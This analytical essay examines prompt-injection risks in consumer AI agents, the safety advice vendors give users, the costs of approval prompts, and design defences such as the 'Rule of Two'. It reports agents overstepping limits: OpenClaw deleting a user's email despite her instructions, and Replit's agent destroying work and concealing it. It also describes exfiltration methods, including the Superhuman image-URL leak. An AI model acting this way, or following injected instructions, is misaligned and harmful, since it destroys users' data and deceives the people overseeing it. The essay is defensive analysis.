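| Knowledge | "Elevated Risk" labels; advice to give narrow instructions | Lists of suspicious signs and of tasks to avoid |
| Attention at the moment of action | Confirmations; Watch Mode (in Atlas) | Manual approval; prompts before deleting or downloading files |
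| A choice at set-up | Logged-out mode (in Atlas); Lockdown Mode | Which folders, sites and apps to connect; approval mode |
| Nothing | Model training, automated monitors, sandboxing | Model training, classifiers, blocked sites |

### Labels and lists of things to avoid

In February 2026, OpenAI started putting the same "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features that connect its products to the internet. A developer who gives Codex network access, for example, sees the label on the settings screen, next to an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company will remove a label once it judges that the feature's risks have fallen enough for general use.

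The label appears when the user is deciding whether to turn a feature on, which is a better time for a warning than the middle of a task. But it only describes the feature, so it can't help the user identify a dangerous web page or email.

Anthropic relies more on lists. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or interact with sites that contain other people's personal information. It also tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown sources. An email inbox is full of other people's personal information, and anyone can send mail to it, so a user who took the advice literally would keep the extension out of their email. That would prevent the theft in the inbox example. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives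 reading an inbox as its first example of what Claude's tools do.

The pages are also inconsistent about whether Claude will enter sensitive data. The Chrome safety page says Claude is prohibited from doing so, while Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August 2026, says Claude may enter potentially sensitive information if the user gives explicit permission. Someone who has read both can't know whether Claude will refuse or ask for permission.

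The same guide prohibits Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content". No model is guaranteed to follow this rule, because none can always identify where an instruction came from.

The "Skip all approvals" mode runs without any checks, and Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts every action, connector, file and app involved. Most people can judge whether they trust an app but have no practical way to check a file for hidden text.

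Both safety pages hold users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages and purchases, regardless of what the users knew. For Cowork, this includes scheduled tasks that run while the user is away. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) observed at Cowork's launch that Anthropic had left users with much of the responsibility for using it securely.

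### Watching the agent work

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) asks users to check every confirmation carefully, including whether the information the agent is about to share is appropriate. It also asks them to watch the agent work on sensitive sites such as a bank's, which OpenAI compares to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Atlas enforced this with Watch Mode, which stopped the agent when the user switched to another tab. This made the agent harder to forget, but the browser could detect only whether the tab was open, not whether the user was looking at it.

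The notice about Atlas's closure mentions neither Watch Mode nor logged-out mode, so it's unclear whether the newer products kept them. OpenAI still expects users to stay attentive. In June 2026, it was telling people using Codex in Chrome to avoid sending highly sensitive data through browser tasks unless the task requires it and they are present to review each prompt. ChatGPT may also show an approval card before it acts in a connected app, and OpenAI says the card names the app and the proposed action. Yan's participants judged prompts with such details fairly well, though far from perfectly.

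Anthropic acknowledges on its Cowork safety page that users can't validate every command, and it no longer expects them to. Instead, it tells them to look for patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or the task growing beyond their request. If something feels wrong, it tells them to stop the task immediately.

These signs are concrete, and some would be useful. A user who asked for a summary of unread email and saw the agent open a folder of tax documents would have good reason to stop it. But an agent doing legitimate research also opens websites the user never mentioned, so the user has to work out which unexpected actions are part of the task. They also have to do it quickly, because the page warns that Claude could act on an attacker's instructions "before you notice".

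Scheduled tasks remove even that chance. Anthropic advises against scheduling anything that sends messages, makes purchases or touches sensitive files, and suggests checking the results after each run. The advice about what to schedule is sound, but a user who checked the results afterwards would miss the theft in the inbox example.

### Limits set in advance

People can also restrict an agent before it starts, so that their safety doesn't depend on spotting an attack. In Atlas, they could let the agent browse while logged out of all sites. In a statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommended this mode for tasks that don't require an account. For logged-in use, he recommended narrow tasks on "very trusted sites".

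That advice works for a shop that controls everything on its own pages, but it helps less with email, because strangers write the messages even when the mail service is trustworthy. An agent that isn't logged in can't read the inbox at all.

The cloud browser makes it easier to stay logged in. To sign it out of a site, users have to clear that site's data in the settings, according to Notebookcheck, a technology site. A compromised agent may be able to use any account with a saved login. In documentation that Notebookcheck quotes, OpenAI concedes that the safeguards "do not eliminate every risk".

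Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's strictest option. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it in June to personal accounts, where users can turn it on in the security settings. It limits or turns off live web access, connections to other services, file downloads and several other features. Any browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no request can carry the user's data out to an attacker's website. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model follows an injected instruction.

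Lockdown Mode also limits or turns off Agent Mode, so personal users who want the strongest protection against a compromised agent largely have to give up the agent. Organisations have more choice because their administrators can decide which apps, and which actions within them, stay available.

OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and that it designed the setting for people such as executives at prominent organisations. Willison concluded from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI supports his conclusion by admitting in its post that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some of these risks. Neither OpenAI nor Willison shows that such thefts are common. But an attacker who sends the same injection to thousands of inboxes doesn't need prominent victims, so being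 an ordinary user is only partial protection.

Cowork users choose which folders to connect. Anthropic suggests a separate working folder, with backups, instead of broad access to the computer. In Chrome, it recommends a browser profile that isn't logged in to banking, healthcare or government accounts. A few minutes of preparation would protect users in every later session, even when they aren't paying attention.

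Some choices at set-up remove protection, and the consequences are easy to miss. Cowork normally asks before it permanently deletes a file, but this doesn't apply to *computer use*, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen. With computer use, Claude can also change files outside the connected folders, through any app the user has approved. If the user sets a connected tool to "Always allow", the automated action review in auto mode no longer checks that tool, unless its maker has marked it as destructive. A user who chooses this setting to stop prompts from their mail tool could therefore also turn off the automated review of its actions.

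Anthropic's explanation of the risk is clearer than most. It divides Claude's tools into those that read and those that act, and tells users that a successful injection needs both untrusted content to read and a harmful action to take. Users can apply this rule without recognising an attack, but it doesn't cover cases like the manipulated CV in HAT-Lab, where the harm comes from a person who believes the agent's recommendation.

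### When the software finds the attack first

An agent that detects an injection can ignore it, block the resulting action, or tell the user. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it was training its models to ignore injections or flag them to users. Claude in Chrome has one classifier that checks incoming content and another that checks each action before it runs. When a classifier detects a risk, it blocks the action or pauses it for the user's approval.

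Blocking requires nothing from the user, but it may leave them unaware that someone tried to attack them. The attacker's email could then stay in the inbox, where the agent will read it again the next day. An alert that identified the email would let the user delete or report it.

Asking for approval is riskier because it leaves the decision to the person the attack is meant to get past, and Yan's participants approved many of the overstepping actions the model referred to them. An alert that says what the agent was about to do, and that the idea came from a stranger's email, might get better answers than an ordinary permission prompt. Neither company reports on its safety pages how often people stop a task after an alert, so the best evidence is still HAT-Lab, where participants usually missed the problem even when an alert interrupted them.

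Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded against Claude in Chrome in internal tests that combined known effective techniques. If that rate applied to real attacks, an attacker who reached 10,000 users would succeed with at most eight. The result is strong, but Anthropic tested its own product and warns that new kinds of attack may emerge. The low rate also makes the advice to stay alert harder to follow, because users are watching for rare attacks that two classifiers have already missed.

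### Willison's objection

When Anthropic launched Cowork, it told users on its help page to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, objected that it isn't fair to ask this of ordinary people who don't program. He credited Anthropic with being honest about the danger and assumed it had impressive defences. But no company can guarantee that it will stop every future attack, and Anthropic was leaving part of the remaining risk to people with no training in recognising attacks.

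Willison's first session with Cowork shows why users may struggle to spot suspicious actions. He asked it which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. Cowork first ran a search command, which the interface displayed in full. Willison noticed an unfamiliar folder name in the command and worked out that Cowork was probably running in an isolated environment with access only to the folder he had chosen. Someone who doesn't program would probably not have learned this from the same line. Cowork then ran 44 web searches to answer one question. All of them were legitimate, but a user watching for suspicious actions would have had to consider each one.

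Willison had made a similar complaint about OpenAI when Atlas came out in October 2025. The launch material told users to monitor the agent, and Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting them to watch it carefully at all times. Stuckey replied the next day with the statement about logged-out mode, which also said OpenAI was still investing in training, automated monitors and other overlapping protections. This partly answered the objection, because it showed OpenAI wasn't relying on users alone. Willison still worried that talk of several layers of defence would give people a false sense of security if a determined attacker could get through them all.

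Anthropic has also partly answered him in its current pages. The Cowork page still advises users to monitor Claude, in the same words, but now includes examples of what to look for that require no programming knowledge. The product also does some of the monitoring itself. In the Chrome side panel that runs Cowork, automatic approval is the default, so the software notifies the user about an action only if it blocks the action or needs an answer.

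This change makes the user's job easier but gives them less to see. In the older side panel, people who choose manual approval first see a plan listing the websites Claude would visit. The Cowork panel has no such plan, even in manual mode, and users approve or reject each action instead. Claude Code users often rejected the plans they saw, so a plan may be one of the few things people do read.

Willison's objection is convincing when applied to spotting an attack in progress. The experiments support it, and they suggest that programmers wouldn't do much better. It applies less to the rest of Anthropic's advice, since a person can keep financial documents out of a folder without knowing how an injection works. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee caution, since Willison admits in the same post that he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks turned off.

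### Yue's inbox

In the best-known case of a user misjudging an agent, the user was an expert and there was no attacker. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted on 23 February 2026 that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the director's instruction to her agent, which was to check her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, so she believed it would also work on her real one.

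Her real inbox was much larger. An agent's context holds only a limited amount of text, and when it fills up, the software compresses the earlier part, a process called *compaction*. Yue believes her instruction disappeared during compaction, but she isn't certain that this is the whole explanation. She had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

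Yue saw the agent describe the deletions in a chat on her phone as it made them. She typed "do not do that" and several other commands, but the agent carried on until she ran to her computer and shut down the processes there. PC Gamer (2026) reports that, according to another user, the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Yue had tried longer variations but not the word alone. If that is right, OpenClaw's emergency stop was a chat message that looked like any other, and the user had to know the exact word.

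Afterwards, the agent apologised, said it had saved the rule to its memory, and promised it wouldn't happen again. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a line in a chat, but it still works only if the model follows it. An email connection without delete permission would have stopped the deletions whatever the model remembered, and so would a confirmation step enforced by software, like the one Cowork uses for files. A labelled stop button on the phone would at least have limited the damage.

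Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. She had good evidence that the agent was reliable in a small inbox, but wrongly assumed it would be as reliable in a large one. The product's marketing didn't encourage doubt either. The first promise on OpenClaw's website was that it "clears your inbox", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

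Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Kate Crawford, a researcher who discussed the case at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, said it had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete emails. All three accounts go back to Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer suggested that none of it may have been real. Her screenshots and detailed, unflattering explanation make that less likely, but no independent investigation has confirmed what happened.

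Crawford argued that if Meta's head of AI safety has trouble with agents, everyone should ask how companies test them. The question is reasonable, but the case can't show that other people are at greater risk, because an alignment researcher may be more willing than most to try an experimental agent on her own email. The case can't show how often agents delete things without permission either, because nobody knows how many large inboxes OpenClaw has handled without trouble. Crawford also criticised companies that blame "the algorithm" for failures, and wanted audits that trace each failure to whoever was responsible.

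Windows Central mentions an earlier case, from 2025, in which Replit's coding agent destroyed a company's work during a 12-day experiment and then concealed what it had done. In both cases the damage was visible enough for someone to notice and post about it. Reports like these will rarely include a well-hidden injection, because the victim doesn't notice it.

### Demonstrated attacks

Most published prompt injections against consumer agents come from researchers who wanted to show that an attack was possible. They reveal weaknesses in the agents, and sometimes how little a user could have done about them, but they don't show that users suffered losses. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use the technique on a significant scale.

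Willison describes a demonstrated attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI that closely resembles the inbox example. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in an outsider's email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form the attacker controlled.

The attack exploited how the app displayed images. An image's web address can contain extra text, and an app requests that address when it tries to show the image. Superhuman's security settings blocked images from most outside addresses but allowed them from the Google site that also hosts Google Forms. If the assistant's reply included an image address that pointed to the attacker's form and contained private text, displaying the reply could send that text to the form.

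The user would probably have thought a summary was safe because it only involves reading. An approval prompt for sending email wouldn't have appeared, since the assistant never sent an email. Anthropic's distinction between tools that read and tools that act would also have been misleading here, because displaying the answer was enough to leak the data. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw without users having to do anything.

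## The arguments for and against less convenient agents

In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. Whether agents should be less convenient also depends on how often they do harm, how bad the harm is, how much each interruption burdens users, and whether something else would prevent the harm with less burden.

### The case for friction

The first of four premises in the case for friction is that agents will stay vulnerable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. But few people need a guarantee. They already accept similar risks, such as carrying bank cards that thieves can steal. If attacks on agents succeed as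 rarely as the companies' own tests suggest, constant interruptions could do more harm than the attacks. Anyone who argues for friction therefore has to show how large the risk is.

The second premise is that some harm is irreversible. Once a stranger has someone's tax documents, nobody can take them back. Most of what an agent does, such as drafting a reply or moving a file, is easier to undo. So this premise supports friction before a few kinds of action, and a product could make some of those reversible instead.

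The third premise is that a pause gives the user a chance to catch a bad action. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the overstepping actions when they had to approve each one, but most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they had a pause too. A pause does little for users who can't tell what they are approving or have stopped reading.

Finally, other people bear part of the loss. An inbox contains messages from colleagues, clients and relatives who never agreed to let an agent read them, and a user who considers only their own losses will choose too little protection for these people. This is a good argument for protection but a weak one for approval prompts, which leave other people's safety to a user with little to lose. A restriction that the user can't click past would protect other people better, and so might a rule that makes the company pay for the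 damage.

### Herley's argument about attention

The best-known argument against burdening users predates agents. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are often rational. Security experts tend to count the benefit of their advice but not the value of the user's time. Herley calculated that, at twice the US minimum wage, an hour from each of the country's 180 million online adults was worth $2.6 billion.

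His main example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences. Averaged over all users, that is about 2.2 minutes each per year. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as it would save even if it prevented every attack. The financial losses were also small, at about 33 cents per user per year, and banks usually refunded them. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days of discovering it, even if they had been careless.

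Herley's calculation is a useful corrective, but parts of it don't apply to agents. A bank can't refund a leaked medical record. A payment made by an agent that the user chose to connect may not count as unauthorised, and Anthropic states on its safety pages that users are responsible for what Claude does on their behalf. Averages can also mislead when a few losses are very large. People buy fire insurance even though it costs more than their average loss from fires. Similarly, someone could sensibly accept more interruptions than the calculation justifies in order to avoid a disaster.

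The protection itself may also be partly why the rate of harm is low. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. But he observed that attackers avoided using certificates because a faulty one would trigger the warning, so the warnings may have deterred some attacks without anyone noticing. Similarly, if agents stopped asking before they made payments, criminals would have more reason to plant payment instructions.

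Herley's argument is most convincing against advice that requires daily vigilance, such as watching an agent for suspicious behaviour, and much weaker against a restriction that takes a few minutes to set up. He still wanted experts to give advice, but he wanted them to measure how many people each attack harms, rank their advice by importance, and direct it at the people most at risk.

### How friction can backfire

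People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, so an agent that asks about every harmless command uses up attention its user will need for a harmful one. This is a good argument against frequent prompts, but not against rare ones. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, which most users rarely saw, stayed effective for months.

Annoyed users may also turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, though some users may have had good reason. A company could remove the option, as Chrome did for certificate warnings on some important sites. But people can switch to another agent more easily than they can give up a website they need, so a strict product may lose users to one with weaker protections. If so, the friction would have to be required by a rule that applies to every company, or be mild enough to tolerate.

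Warnings can also create false confidence. In HAT-Lab, people who missed the attacks often trusted AI more after seeing stronger warnings. The added trust matters if they then delegate riskier tasks, which the study didn't measure. Replacing warnings with silent protection might not avoid this problem, because advertising the protection could reassure people just as much.

### Who gets the blame

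An approval prompt also creates a record that the user agreed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why this might be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began.

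Her second example shows how a warning can make things worse. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which slowed the plane until its wings lost lift. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor because of icing.

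Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technician had no way of knowing, and the press blamed the computer. The user in the inbox example is in a similar position if the agent shows no approval prompt. If it first shows them a line of code and an "Allow" button, they become much easier to blame but are hardly better able to prevent the theft.

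Elish was writing about public blame rather than legal liability, and her examples mostly involve trained operators and famous accidents. She doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, or that automation has made flying safer overall. Blaming the user is also sometimes fair. Someone who reads that an agent wants to send last year's tax return to an unfamiliar address, and clicks "Allow" anyway, had a reasonable chance to stop it. Her argument therefore applies to prompts that people can't judge. It gives companies a reason to write clearer prompts, and to accept responsibility where no wording would help.

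### A rule for when to interrupt

These considerations can be combined in a simple rule. An agent should interrupt its user before an action if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful,
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead,
- *d* is the chance that the user catches a harmful action when asked, and
- *c* is the cost of the interruption.

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. Herley proposed a similar test, in which security advice is worth following only if it costs less than the harm of an attack multiplied by how much the advice reduces the chance of one.

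Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and would cost $5,000. If the user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, asking the user about each action saves an average of 1/10,000 × $5,000 × 0.136, or about $0.07 per action. If answering takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, each answer costs about $0.17. Asking about every action would therefore cost more than it saves.

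Now suppose that all the harm comes from the riskiest 2% of actions and that software can identify them. The chance of harm from one of these actions is 1 in 200, which is 50 times the average for all actions. Asking about one of them prevents an average loss of $3.40, about 20 times the cost of asking.

Apart from the catch rate, these numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the result.

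| Assumption | Average loss prevented per prompt | Cost per prompt | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | $0.07 | $0.17 | No |
| Same, but a harmful action costs $50,000 | $0.68 | $0.17 | Yes |
| Same as the first row, but users catch 60% | $0.30 | $0.17 | Yes |
| Ask only about the riskiest 2% | $3.40 | $0.17 | Yes |
| Same, but users catch only 5% | $1.25 | $0.17 | Yes |

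The third row uses roughly the catch rate from Yan's experiment, where the prompts described each action in plain language. If people caught as many harmful actions in everyday use, clearer prompts might therefore make it worthwhile to ask much more often. Ten seconds per prompt is a reasonable guess, because Yan's participants took about eight.

The rule leaves out some of the costs of asking. Users sometimes refuse actions they need, and Yan's participants refused about 6% of them. If each mistaken refusal wastes two minutes, worth $2, the average cost of a prompt rises by $0.12 to about $0.29, almost as much as the $0.30 benefit in the third row. An interruption can also break someone's concentration for much longer than ten seconds.

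The rule also shows how users' interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and the user catches 13.6% of such actions. Asking prevents an average loss of $0.68 and costs the user $0.17, so it is worthwhile if everyone's losses count. But if the user would bear only a tenth of the loss, asking is worth only about $0.07 to them. Turning the prompts off would then be rational for the user but bad for everyone else. Herley complained that security experts don't count the burdens they impose on users, and here the user doesn't count the losses that fall on other people.

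### Why fewer prompts can catch more

The discussion so far has been based on people catching the same share of harmful actions however often the agent asks. In Anthropic's test, they caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The table is for an agent that takes 10,000 actions over many sessions, one of them harmful. Its figures are based on the assumption that people who see every action catch harmful ones at the lower rate, and that people who see only the riskiest 200 catch them at the higher rate.

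| | Ask about all 10,000 | Ask about the riskiest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the harmful action | 5% | 17% |
| Average loss prevented | $250 | $850 |
| Cost of answering | $1,667 | $33 |

When the harmful action is one of only 200 prompts, a fiftieth of the total, the user has a 17% chance of catching it. That is more than three times the chance when the user is asked about everything. The software that chooses the prompts doesn't have to be very good. If it has a 30% chance of including the harmful action among the 200, the user's overall chance of catching it is 30% of 17%, or about 5%, which is as good as asking about everything.

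The catch rate may not rise this much. When a model filtered the prompts in Yan's experiment, people saw about half as many but blocked slightly fewer of the overstepping actions than people who saw every prompt. Filtering may make people assume that the software has already caught the serious problems. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. A rare prompt would therefore need to include enough information for a user who hasn't followed the agent's earlier work to judge the action. *Are You Sure?* likewise argues for interruptions that are easy to check, which it calls "calibrated friction".

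Unlike ordinary errors, attacks can be adapted to avoid a filter. An attacker who learns which actions trigger a confirmation prompt will look for one that doesn't. They can also disguise a harmful action as part of the task, which makes a prompt less likely to appear and the user less likely to refuse. The steps an attack requires are harder to disguise. To steal a user's tax documents, for example, an attacker has to get them out of the user's account somehow. This is a reason to restrict what an agent can do, as well as to look for suspicious requests.

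### Limiting what an agent can combine

Willison gave the best-known version of this idea in June 2025. He warned against combining a "lethal trifecta" in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, as in the inbox example.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session, unless a person supervises it or the developer has another reliable way to check its actions:

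- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The third item is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting files. But an agent with only two of the three can still do harm. For example, if it reads strangers' text and can make changes, an attacker could make it post something false even if it has no access to private data.

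The agent in the inbox example has all three. Any agent that reads email has at least two, because an inbox contains private information and messages from strangers. Under Meta's rule, the agent in the example would need approval before it sent anything. So the rule still requires approval prompts for email, but it shows where they matter most. Users don't need to recognise an attack, but someone still has to know what each connected app can do, and that should be the developer's job. Few users of Superhuman's email assistant could have guessed that displaying an image was a way to communicate with an attacker.

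Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply the same principle inside an agent. Once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service bot built this way could send someone a link to their last order, but an agent that never sees the results can't summarise an inbox.

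A more flexible design makes the agent set its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks for a summary of their unread email, the plan has steps for reading and summarising the messages but none for sending email, and an attacker's message can't add one. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan includes sending an email, with the boss's address fixed in advance. Text planted in the calendar couldn't redirect that email, but it could change what the email said.

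Another design divides the work between two models:

1. The first model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text.
2. It passes the emails to a second model, which can read them but can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software stores the second model's answer under a label, such as "summary".
4. The first model decides what to do with the labelled answer without reading it.
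5. The software inserts the actual text when it displays the summary.

An injection could make the summary false, but it couldn't make the first model open the tax documents. The software would also have to remove any links or images in the summary that could leak data when the app displays them.

These designs make agents less capable. A user could no longer ask an agent to read an email and do whatever it asks, because a stranger could then control the agent's actions by sending an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this loss is worth accepting for agents with a specific job. People who want an agent that can do anything are harder to persuade, but they would lose only some tasks, while having to check every action slows down all of them.

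### Plans, sandboxes, undo and automated review

Other measures also reduce how much depends on the user's attention during a task.

| Measure | What it costs in convenience | What the user still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing files and accounts at set-up | A few minutes, and more when a task needs something new | Which data would do harm if it leaked |
| Reviewing a plan | One pause per task | Which steps the task needs |
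| Limiting what an agent can combine | Some tasks need approval or become impossible | Little, if the product enforces the limit |
| Sandbox | Set-up, and failures when the agent needs outside access | What is inside, and whether data can leave |
| Undo | A delay before some actions take effect | That something has gone wrong, while there is still time |
| Automated action review | Some wrongly blocked actions | Which actions are too important to leave to it |

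Choosing what an agent can access at set-up is often the least burdensome precaution, because the user does it once and benefits every time. Suppose again that one action in 10,000 causes a $5,000 loss, an average of $0.50 per action. If five minutes of set-up, worth $5, prevents half of that loss, the savings equal the value of the user's time after 20 actions. But people have to choose before they know what they will need, and if the agent keeps failing for lack of access, many will connect everything. Products could help by offering a narrow set of permissions for common tasks, so that people don't have to work them out themselves.

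In plan review, people judge decisions they understand, and Claude Code's users rejected many of the plans they saw. But plan review protects against injections only if the software then stops the agent from departing from the plan.

A sandbox protects what is outside it, so if the user puts their tax documents inside and leaves the internet connection open, the agent can still leak them. A sandbox can still be worth the trouble, as an example in Willison's reply to Anthropic's post about auto mode shows. A software package comes with instructions to download some "model files" before running its tests, but the download is a second, malicious package that steals any data it can reach. Following the instructions looks like an ordinary step in the job, and Willison wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop it. If the agent ran in a sandbox with no valuable data inside, the malicious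 package couldn't steal anything that mattered.

Undo limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely. If an email program keeps deleted messages for a month, an agent that empties an inbox wastes its user's time but destroys nothing. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes gives the user a second chance to stop one. This works well for visible mistakes, because the user doesn't have to catch them at the moment of approval. It is much less useful against a hidden theft, because the user has to notice it before the message leaves, and in HAT-Lab's email task the agent deleted the evidence.

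Automated action review requires the least from users, and in Anthropic's test it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Its main weakness is that it can make the same mistake for thousands of users at once, whereas people make different mistakes. It also needs a good account of what the user wanted. So users still need to understand the risk well enough to state their limits clearly and keep the most serious decisions for themselves.

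These measures do little about an agent that gives bad advice, such as recommending the wrong candidate because of hidden text in a CV. To catch the error, the employer would have to read the CV or ask a second system that the text hadn't influenced.

### Autonomy and paternalism

Some people will want to take the risk, and restricting them for their own protection is paternalistic. The usual objection to paternalism is that adults may run their own lives. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this view in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason to override their choices.

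Mill made an exception that suits agents well. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and they know it, the passer-by should warn them and let them choose. Someone whose agent is about to send their tax documents to a stranger hasn't chosen that risk, so stopping the agent carries out their wishes, as pulling someone back from the unsafe bridge does. A developer who turns off all approvals in an environment with nothing valuable in it is more like the person who knows the bridge is risky.

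Users may also judge the risks better than experts do. Herley argued that experts who want people to behave differently must show that those people have miscalculated, and that experts usually lack the data to do so. Experiments in which people fail to notice an attack don't provide that data, because someone can be bad at spotting attacks and still be right that attacks are rare. A user who turns off the prompts after never catching anything with them may have judged both the risk and their own attention correctly.

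This defence doesn't cover risks to others. An employee who connects an agent to a client database risks the clients' data, and an employer can forbid this without being paternalistic. Less obviously, connecting an agent to a personal inbox also risks other people's data, because the inbox contains their messages.

A default that people can change is a reasonable compromise for risks that fall mostly on the user. It protects people who never open the settings and leaves the decision to those who do. It is difficult to decide how hard the default should be to change. If it takes one click, annoyed users will turn the protection off without thinking. An extra step that appears once, when someone removes a limit, is easier to justify than one that interrupts every task afterwards. Each extra confirmation is also more of a burden for some people, such as those who use an agent because they can't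 easily operate a mouse.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with users' understanding in two places. Article 4 covers AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. From February 2025, organisations that supplied or used AI systems had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

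The EU weakened this duty in 2026. The European Commission first proposed removing it from organisations altogether, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The version in force since 27 July instead requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The duty covers staff and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf, such as contractors. It doesn't require anyone to teach a person who uses an agent for their own email at home. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations can choose their own training and don't need certificates. It recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could breach the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

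But a record of attendance doesn't show that anyone behaves more safely, and the training experiments give little reason to assume they do. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief, recommends developing validated tests before introducing certificates. It cites a 2024 review which found that the existing validated scales were for students and the general population. The brief suggests that all workers learn about risks such as invented facts, bias and data exposure, and that people who use AI in their jobs also learn how their particular systems fail. Prompt injection isn't among the risks it lists for everyone, though it would fit in the training for people who use AI in their jobs. An organisation could therefore give its staff a sensible general course without telling them that a stranger's email can redirect their agent.

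Article 14 addresses automation bias directly, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that Article 26(2) sets more specific competence and training requirements for organisations that use these systems than Article 4 does.

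An agent that sorts job applications would probably count as high-risk, while one that only summarises personal email probably wouldn't. The 2026 amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 14 has one advantage over a warning label: it makes the company responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, which partly answers Elish's concern about blaming the nearest person. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Peters and Scharlau's participants accepted almost as much wrong advice after a call for scepticism as without one. Overseers who have training and a stop button could still be unable to tell when to press it.
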